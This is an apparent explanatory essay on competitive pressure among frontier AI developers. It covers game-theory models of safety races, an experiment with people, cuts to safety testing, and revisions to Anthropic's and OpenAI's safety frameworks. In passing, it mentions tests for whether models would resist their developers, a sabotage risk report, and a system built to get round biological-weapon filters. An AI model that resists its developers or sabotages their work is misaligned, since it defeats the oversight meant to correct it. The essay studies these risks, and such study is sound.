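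That seems to count against openness between developers, but Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. When the risk is moderate, companies can sustain restraint only if the delay is short, because a longer one lets a company that breaks restraint build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the risk is high enough, restraint holds however long the delay is.

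The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep choosing, so they can use information to catch a cheat and respond. It is dangerous for a company to know that a rival is three weeks behind, but useful for it to know that the rival has kept its promise to slow down. Public rankings show a lot about companies' relative progress and almost nothing about whether they keep such promises. An inspector who checked whether a company was holding back would probably also learn how capable its models were, so a good inspection scheme would have to limit what the inspector passed on.

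### When does regulation help?

In the models so far, companies work out their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models companies that race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of more successful companies. Playing safe costs money each round, while playing unsafe is free and s times as fast but carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out the company's gains. Unsafe companies may also get caught and earn nothing that round. Some companies always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their opponent.

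When the final prize is near and much larger than ordinary revenue, two safe companies finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe companies also split it, and finish s times as quickly, but each has a probability p of losing its share. Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, p must be above about 33%.

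Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk is much higher. A safe company gets half the prize against another safe company and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets half the prize against another unsafe company and all of it against a safe one. As before, it gets the prize s times as quickly, but only with probability 1 − p. When the payoffs against both kinds of opponent are added together, safe companies do better only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, so p has to exceed 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% in the same example.

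Regulation helps when the risk is between the two thresholds, 33% and 78%, where companies would do better if all were safe but drift towards being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Above 78%, companies learn to be safe without help, so rules change little. Below 33%, forcing companies to be safe makes them worse off on average, because they give up speed to avoid a risk that was worth taking. When more than two teams race for a nearby prize, the dilemma zone expands until there is no level of risk at which companies become safe voluntarily, because a single unsafe team can beat all the careful ones.

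When the prize is far away, companies depend on the revenue from each round and usually play safe. At fairly low levels of risk, they do so even though they would earn more on average by taking chances, and Han and colleagues think policy should encourage more risk-taking there. A regulator who misjudged how near the prize was could therefore encourage risk-taking when caution was needed, or the reverse.

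These conclusions depend heavily on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the payoffs of the companies in the race, leaving out customers and bystanders. By this measure, regulators should stay away even when an unsafe company has a 30% chance of losing everything. That may be reasonable for a race to build a better translation app, but not for a technology that could kill people who never entered the race. Adding the public's losses would lower the 33% threshold, perhaps to almost nothing, and widen the range of cases in which rules help. Han and colleagues also test a version in which the racers share the damage, and the thresholds for a nearby prize stay the same, but that version still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

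Who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same companies in networks. A regular grid, where every company has the same number of rivals, changes almost nothing. A network with a few highly connected companies and many minor ones produces much less unsafe behaviour, and Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on a few. This is encouraging for the wider AI industry, but the frontier is a handful of companies that all compete directly, which is closer to the case where the network doesn't reduce unsafe behaviour.

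### An experiment with people

Most of this is theory, and until recently hardly anyone had tested it on people. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported an online experiment that 340 people completed. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. Every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount:

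| Player's payoff | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied took half each. Players who won or tied risked a setback in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. That risk was the share of rounds they had played unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who played unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

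The maximum risk also determines what kind of game people were playing. If each player always made the same choice, two safe players would expect 59 units each and two unsafe players 68 each, before accounting for the risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players still do slightly better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, it is an assurance game. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, but no group played at a risk in that range.

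From the second round on, people still played unsafe an average of 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The 90% group was no more careful than the 60% group, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted it would be. They had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict how they played, but it didn't.

The rules gave players a good reason to play unsafe, even though doing so looks reckless in an assurance game. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player can play unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and collect the whole prize. In a nine-round race in the 60% group, this carries a setback risk of under 7%. Always playing safe therefore loses to anyone who notices this option.

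The opponent's previous move mattered more than the maximum risk. Among players who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that they would play unsafe in the next round. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned, which accounts for some pairs playing unsafe more often than others, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

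The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Fernández Domingos and Han show the effect of being ahead or behind in a chart and in regressions, but don't give simple rates for each. In the most detailed regression, after a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, a result that only just reached significance. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were a little more likely to be unsafe again. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" therefore describes only some moments in the game.

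The comparison between risk levels also has problems. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of the participants they analysed in that group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between 64% and 56% is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

The experiment's biggest limitation here is that it had no group that played alone for the same rewards, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. It shows how people behave when they compete for a £2 prize over about nine rounds. Their reaction to an opponent's last move is still worth taking seriously, because it matches a large body of earlier research on repeated games. If developers behave similarly, one company's visible shortcut could lead to several others.

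Running the experiment on AI models instead of people hasn't filled the gap. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race with two to five players. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors, and each model had its own pattern. But some models lost track of the state of the race even though they could recite the rules, so Pham and colleagues warn against reading much strategy into the models' moves.

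### Which assumptions matter most?

Nearly all these models have one winner. In the experiment, a half-step lead was worth 100 units. Today's market is different because several companies can grow at once. When coming second pays well, enmity is low, and a leader can be careful even with a small lead. The race to a decisive capability is much closer to the models. A company that expects recursive self-improvement will therefore behave as if enmity were high and cut precautions, whether or not its forecast is right.

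Developers would have reasons to hurry even without competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: a preference for earlier profits, the fact that much of the danger falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Merging all the developers into one company would end the contest, but the company would still want its profits soon, and most of the people it endangered would still not be its shareholders.

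It also matters who suffers in a disaster. Coming second would not protect a company from an AI catastrophe, but in the experiment only the winner could have a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best of the simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare therefore involves deliberately staying half a step behind a reckless opponent.

A disaster that hits everyone equally may not deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a danger appears in every player's calculation and cancels out, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. The table for a 30% risk shows the same effect. Against a fast rival, a company scores −19 if it is careful and −12 if it is fast, and both scores include the same 12-point expected loss from disaster. The difference between them would still be 7 if the disaster were a hundred times worse.

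If a company's rivals are careful, it has to weigh the full harm of a disaster, because none will happen unless the company causes it. The size of a possible catastrophe therefore deters companies that think their own restraint could help prevent it, but not companies that are sure someone else will go ahead. Many people at the frontier companies are sure, or say they are, that someone else will. When a smaller accident happens, the company responsible bears much of the harm itself through lost customers, suspended tests and lawsuits. Competition should therefore weaken precautions against small accidents less than precautions against the worst ones.

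The least realistic assumption is probably that safety work only slows a developer down, although Bova and colleagues note that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield found real incentives to cut corners on costly safety standards. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so some safety work improves the product. If the Armstrong model were changed so that a better product made up for half the speed a team loses through its precautions, the second team would have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake. The leader's safety level would double, from 0.3 to 0.6 in the earlier example with full enmity.

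That gives companies a reason to prefer the kinds of safety customers can see. Throwing away three days of training or keeping a suspicious model off the market for two months does much less for sales. If a company skipped tests for whether a model would resist its developers, customers wouldn't notice until the model resisted. Competition could make models more reliable in everyday use while weakening the precautions against rare and extreme failures.

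Finally, in most of the models every company has the same accurate view of the danger, whereas real developers disagree about it. In the two-company example at the start, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of disaster reaches 20%. Suppose one company puts that chance at 30% and the other at 10%. The worried company would hold back if its rival did, but the confident one gains by being fast whatever its rival does. The worried company can work this out, so it is fast as well. If its estimate is right, both have made a bad mistake, and the confident company never thought it was taking much of a risk.

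The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them badly underestimates the danger, and one is enough to prevent an agreement. Better evidence about the risk could therefore help a lot, as long as all the companies accepted it. But it could also make an agreement harder, because solid evidence that the chance of disaster was only 5% would put both of these companies in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would break the agreement unless someone enforced it.

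## Has competition weakened companies' safety work and their promises to stop?

Competition has weakened companies' promises to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, citing its rivals' likely behaviour as a main reason. The effect on everyday safety work is less clear. OpenAI gave testers less time as competition grew, but it also automated many of its tests. Companies under similar pressure have behaved quite differently, and they have also copied good practices from one another.

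### Shorter tests before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on testing new models for danger. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Some staff and outside groups had recently had only days for testing, compared with six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less. Another person, who had tested GPT-4, told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months of testing.

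When Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It attributes OpenAI's more frequent releases to advances in reasoning, which had let the company improve its models with less training than before. OpenAI therefore ran automated tests on every important model and added slower "deep dives", sometimes with outside experts, when the results left doubts. On this account, the six months spent testing GPT-4 are a poor comparison, because GPT-4 was a huge step up from its predecessor and people did most of the testing by hand.

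That argument is partly convincing. An overnight test can replace weeks of manual questioning, and frequent testing can lead to sloppy work. Anthropic found that repeating its full set of tests every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests, so in 2024 it switched to running them every six months.

Some dangers, however, can only be studied slowly. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon. When it announced the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) complained that the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Automation doesn't solve that problem, so developers would have to release models more slowly or accept that they will sell each one before anyone has a good estimate of these dangers.

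The clearest sign that competition was responsible comes from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test it, because executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI launched it the day before the conference opened. The company told the Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The evidence is less direct for the 2025 cuts, where testers and reporters mostly inferred the link to competition from the timing.

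Disorganisation may also have played a part, because a company that loses track of its own standards could miss them without anyone deciding to. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so scattered inside the company that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

### The fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team.

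When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over safety for some time. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to the fifth it had promised.

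The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, so safety research's share could shrink as the company added more. If OpenAI had tripled its computing power within a year, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the total. According to Fortune, OpenAI didn't keep even this limited promise.

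The case shows that OpenAI's product business limited its safety team's resources, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of rivals. OpenAI was short of chips after ChatGPT's success, and any chip Leike's team used couldn't serve customers or train the next model. A company with no competitors would face some of the same conflict. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and after Altman returned, Sutskever had little influence left to defend his team's budget. Competition made the chips more valuable, and the board crisis probably made it easier for OpenAI to refuse the team's requests.

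### Late paperwork and mediocre grades

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities, its dangers and how it was tested. In 2023 the leading American companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports for all significant new models. In 2025 several developers published them late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first model card about three weeks later, saying that the early release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July and published the model card in August.

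When a company releases a model before publishing its safety report, people are already using the model while outsiders still can't check the company's reasoning. By the time the report appears, there is little chance of changing the decision to release it. A late report doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests. Calling a model "experimental" is particularly convenient because the company can compete for users immediately and publish the report later.

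The lack of any penalty for late reports probably explains these delays better than competition does. Companies that cared less about the promise could publish late without being punished. Anthropic faced the same competition and published system cards for its main models on the day it released them, and OpenAI usually did too. Writing up tests that a company has already run also takes little time compared with training a model.

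The best-known comparison of the companies is the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades each developer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes it. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that could threaten human survival.

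OpenAI and Anthropic had the best grades, although they were competing most closely. If pressure from rivals were the main influence on how careful a company was, they should have had some of the worst. Companies further behind may cut more corners to catch up, as the weaker teams do in some models of the race. The leaders also have more money, larger safety teams and more journalists watching them, which could explain their grades too. Several grades rose slightly from the July 2025 edition, although the two editions used slightly different measures. The panel relies heavily on what companies publish, so it can underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well.

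### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was meant to work as a set of if-then rules. If a model could do a particular dangerous thing, Anthropic would need a particular set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before it went further. ASL-3, for instance, deals mainly with models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in later.

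Anthropic said at the time that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Many people took this as a promise to stop, whatever anyone else did.

Even the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. Williams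 and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that this made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

Few people outside Anthropic seem to have read it that way, and the company's staff did not always correct them. One reader commented on Karnofsky's forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky accepts in the post that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He had helped devise such policies with METR in 2023, and he later led the rewrite of Anthropic's.

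Anthropic also changed its rules when it was close to having to meet them. In May 2025, the month it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into use, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one. Karnofsky adds that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

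### What version 3.0 removed

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and divided the company's old commitments in two. Anthropic promised to keep some safeguards, notably ASL-3, regardless of what its competitors did. The more demanding ones, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following" these unilaterally.

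Anthropic now promises to delay development for safety in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of large, top-level research teams or greatly speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can already make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until its safety measures were at least as good as theirs.

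The frontier in late 2026 fits neither description, because nobody has a clear lead and nobody has shown that its competitors have the danger under control. People would want a careful company to hold back in a close race with some careless participants, but in that case Anthropic promises only to explain itself. It might still pause. In April 2026 it added a reminder that it was free to do so at any time, and in the July edition it wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises don't cover.

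Anthropic replaced the old promise with new disclosure duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that add significant danger, with its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. One goal was to build, by January 2027, a system that could find ways round its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October.

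Anthropic has since tightened some of the rules and loosened others. The trust that helps choose its board can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But under a change made in July, the company need only share the complete report with 200 employees, whereas it had promised to share it with all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic reasonably wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew, but many safety staff may now know less about the risks than version 3.0 entitled them to.

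### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 starts with competition. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

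Karnofsky gives a different account. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to fix design flaws. The biggest was that the higher levels required something nobody could do. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. RAND, an American research institute, grades this kind of security on a five-level scale and considers the top level impossible at present without help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky could see no way to be ready except to pause, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

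Another flaw was that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to judge its models honestly. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop, which would do the company enormous harm. Karnofsky felt great pressure inside the company to conclude that models had not crossed them. He doesn't believe the company's judgments were unreasonable, but he wanted the pressure gone.

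The timing gives outsiders some reason to worry about those calls. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy updates page that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, leaving only a much higher one for AI research. To its credit, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold to require it. But the threshold itself didn't restrain the company much, because Anthropic removed it just as it was getting close.

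Changed views of the evidence mattered too. In 2023, the people writing these policies imagined that a model would visibly cross a line, and that a company could then sound the alarm and governments would listen. Instead, the evidence has long been ambiguous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a pause on such evidence would look like crying wolf.

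These explanations can all be true. Without any competitors, the security standard would still have been out of reach and the evidence would still have been unclear, but Anthropic could have waited for both to improve without another company taking the lead. Waiting would have lost it a great deal of money, which might have been enough to change its mind anyway. The policy was heading for a pause because its requirements were impossible to meet, and Anthropic's leaders thought a pause would do harm because of competition. Karnofsky would consider slowing down if he could rely on the rest of the industry to do the same, but he thinks some companies close behind would treat Anthropic's pause as an opportunity.

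Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to, because of what it expected its competitors to do. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others carry on, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky defends the timing by arguing that a company that abandons a promise at the last minute sends a worse signal than one that revises it openly and early. That seems right, but the early revision also means that nobody will ever find out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise, or whether a pause by the leading safety-minded company would have led governments to intervene.

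Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather the company say so honestly than make a promise it would break. They also like the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. But they expect that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Going ahead without adequate safeguards would have been a scandal under the old policy, but the company will probably face much less trouble if it publishes a report in which it says the risk is too high and then justifies the release.

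They also think Anthropic could have promised more. It could have guaranteed a minimum budget for safety work, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level, neither of which depends on what competitors do. This is a good objection, because competition only excuses a company from promises that would make it fall behind. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some have stopped giving any weight to developers' safety commitments.

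### The exits in other companies' promises

OpenAI made an older and more generous promise in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

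OpenAI's charter leaves the company a lot of discretion, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI for it to stand aside. It has even more discretion in a tight race. In 2026, for example, it could say that neither it nor Anthropic was clearly about to build AGI first. Anthropic's current policy has the same gap. OpenAI would stand aside if another developer were far ahead, and Anthropic would slow down if it were far ahead itself, but neither promise has much effect while the two companies are level.

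The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which began in December 2023, requires extra safeguards for a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, in most cases before release. A model at the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. For this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

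The same version added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that its change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to changes at the frontier of AI development. Critics quoted in Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, took it as a sign of a race to the bottom.

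Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has also described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Policy | When the company would stop or delay | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI charter, 2018** | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI judges the rival not close or not safe enough |
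| **Anthropic, 2023** | Its models outrun its safety procedures | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| **Anthropic, 2024** | It lacks the required safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | Safeguards fall due at set levels of capability | Other developers do not adopt similar measures |
| **OpenAI, 2025** | A model reaches Critical and no adequate safeguards exist on paper | OpenAI specifies them; a confirmed unsafe release by a rival may lower them |
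| **Anthropic, 2026** | It is clearly ahead, or all close rivals are demonstrably safe | It loses its lead, or matches its rivals' safety |

OpenAI's rule for when it may loosen its safeguards in response to an unsafe competitor is stricter than Anthropic's was in 2024. Anthropic could do so when a competitor was about to cross a risk threshold, whereas OpenAI must confirm that the competitor has already crossed it. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than that competitor's.

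However, that minimum is only as high as the careless rival's standards. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1% while every developer guards its models well, and a careless rival then raises it to 5%. If OpenAI now relaxes its safeguards, the chance might rise only to 5.2%, because attackers can already use the rival's model. OpenAI could reasonably say that this isn't a meaningful increase. But if several companies each made a similar change, each could defend its decision, and the chance of an attack would stay well above 1% even if the careless rival later withdrew its model.

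The clause is plainly a response to competition, because it is about competitors, but that doesn't show that competition has weakened any actual safeguard. Other changes OpenAI made at the same time have little to do with rivals. For example, it stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the framework's dangers and chose to handle it through its usage rules. It also paid more attention to models that misbehave inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by an outside critic, welcomes that improvement but finds the framework too vague about how sure OpenAI needs to be that its safeguards work.

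### The halt clause meets a real model

OpenAI's instruction to halt was first seriously tested in August 2026. Early results from Astra, a model still in development, were so strong that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. A model with that ability can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced stricter security, monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, and a pause limited to internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI described these safeguards as a guide to the pace of development. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that by September 1 a broad release was close, with only selected testers allowed to use the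 model's full power.

Whether this kept the promise is open to interpretation. OpenAI can argue that failing to rule out a capability is not the same as finding it, and that the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which the new controls might count as. A stricter reader would answer that a company unsure whether its model is critically dangerous should act as though it is, and that OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it got this far. OpenAI's second argument exposes a weakness in the clause, because a company in a hurry can end a halt sooner by writing the standard quickly.

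There is no direct evidence that competitors influenced the decision, and OpenAI did not mention any when it announced it. The decision is also the most favourable recent example of a safety framework at work. Test results led the company to tell the public within a day about a danger in an unreleased model, and to interrupt some of its own work. Without the framework, OpenAI would have had no threshold to announce and much less reason to explain itself.

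### What companies copied from each other

Competition has sometimes pushed standards up as well as down. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. Several state and foreign laws now require large developers to publish such frameworks.

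Some of the measures that spread between companies gave real protection. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block help with biological and chemical weapons. Karnofsky is confident that the company would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the policy, because the work needed people from many departments who had other priorities. Other companies then introduced similar filters. The new policy also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it works markedly better and costs about the same, but not necessarily to delay anything while it does so.

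Rivalry over safety is only one possible cause of this copying. Governments were also pushing companies to publish frameworks, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The timing of the filters is ambiguous too. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic when it described its own extra precautions for biology in June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3. But the two companies had models of similar ability, so each would have reached its own danger threshold at around the same time even if it had ignored the other. The footnotes are better evidence because OpenAI names its sources in them.

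Developers mostly matched each other on safety measures that required few resources or that customers hardly noticed, such as reports, tests and narrow filters. None matched a promise that could have delayed it by months. Escape clauses also spread: METR recommended in 2023 that companies leave themselves some flexibility in case incautious developers rushed ahead, and by April 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had wording to that effect.

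Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. OpenAI, at least, did not do so straight away. When it published a separate document in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, it stressed that the Preparedness Framework, with its instruction to halt, was still the foundation of its approach. Three months later it had to decide what to do about Astra.

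## If a careful company stopped, would a less careful one take its place?

If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped for good, rivals would probably build equally powerful models within months. It is much less certain that those rivals would be more reckless, or that a careful company prevents more harm by staying in the race than it causes by speeding it up. All three points must be true to support the replacement argument, which is that stopping doesn't help because a less careful company would take the careful one's place.

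### From fear of Google to Anthropic

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, a year earlier. Altman, Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

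OpenAI's founders soon had similar worries about each other. In 2017, when Musk wanted control of the company, Sutskever and Brockman objected that he might end up with absolute control of AGI, the kind of outcome they had founded OpenAI to prevent. Musk left the board the following year and started xAI in 2023. By then Amodei and several colleagues had also left, to found Anthropic. Their theory, as Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was that a company that built AI carefully could make the total risk lower than it would be without it.

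The founders of each company wanted a safer alternative to existing developers, and each new company added another competitor to the race. They can't all have been right that theirs was the most responsible company.

### The five premises

Applied to a company such as Anthropic, the argument has five premises:

1. Other developers would build equally powerful AI anyway.
2. They would be less careful.
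3. A place at the frontier lets a careful company make the outcome safer.
4. Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.
5. It stays careful even though it faces the same pressures as everyone else.

The conclusion fails if any of these is badly wrong. If the rivals were just as careful, for instance, it wouldn't matter which company led.

Amodei accepts the replacement argument only within limits. He thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Someone who accepted the argument without limits would keep going even then, as long as a less careful company was still in the race and a more careful one might slightly improve the odds of a good outcome.

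### How quickly could rivals catch up?

The leading developers are so close together that one company's exit would hardly delay the technology. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, at the short end of his range. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI would still have models about as good as those Anthropic sells.

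Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because the company didn't want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race began anyway. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the race by a few months at most.

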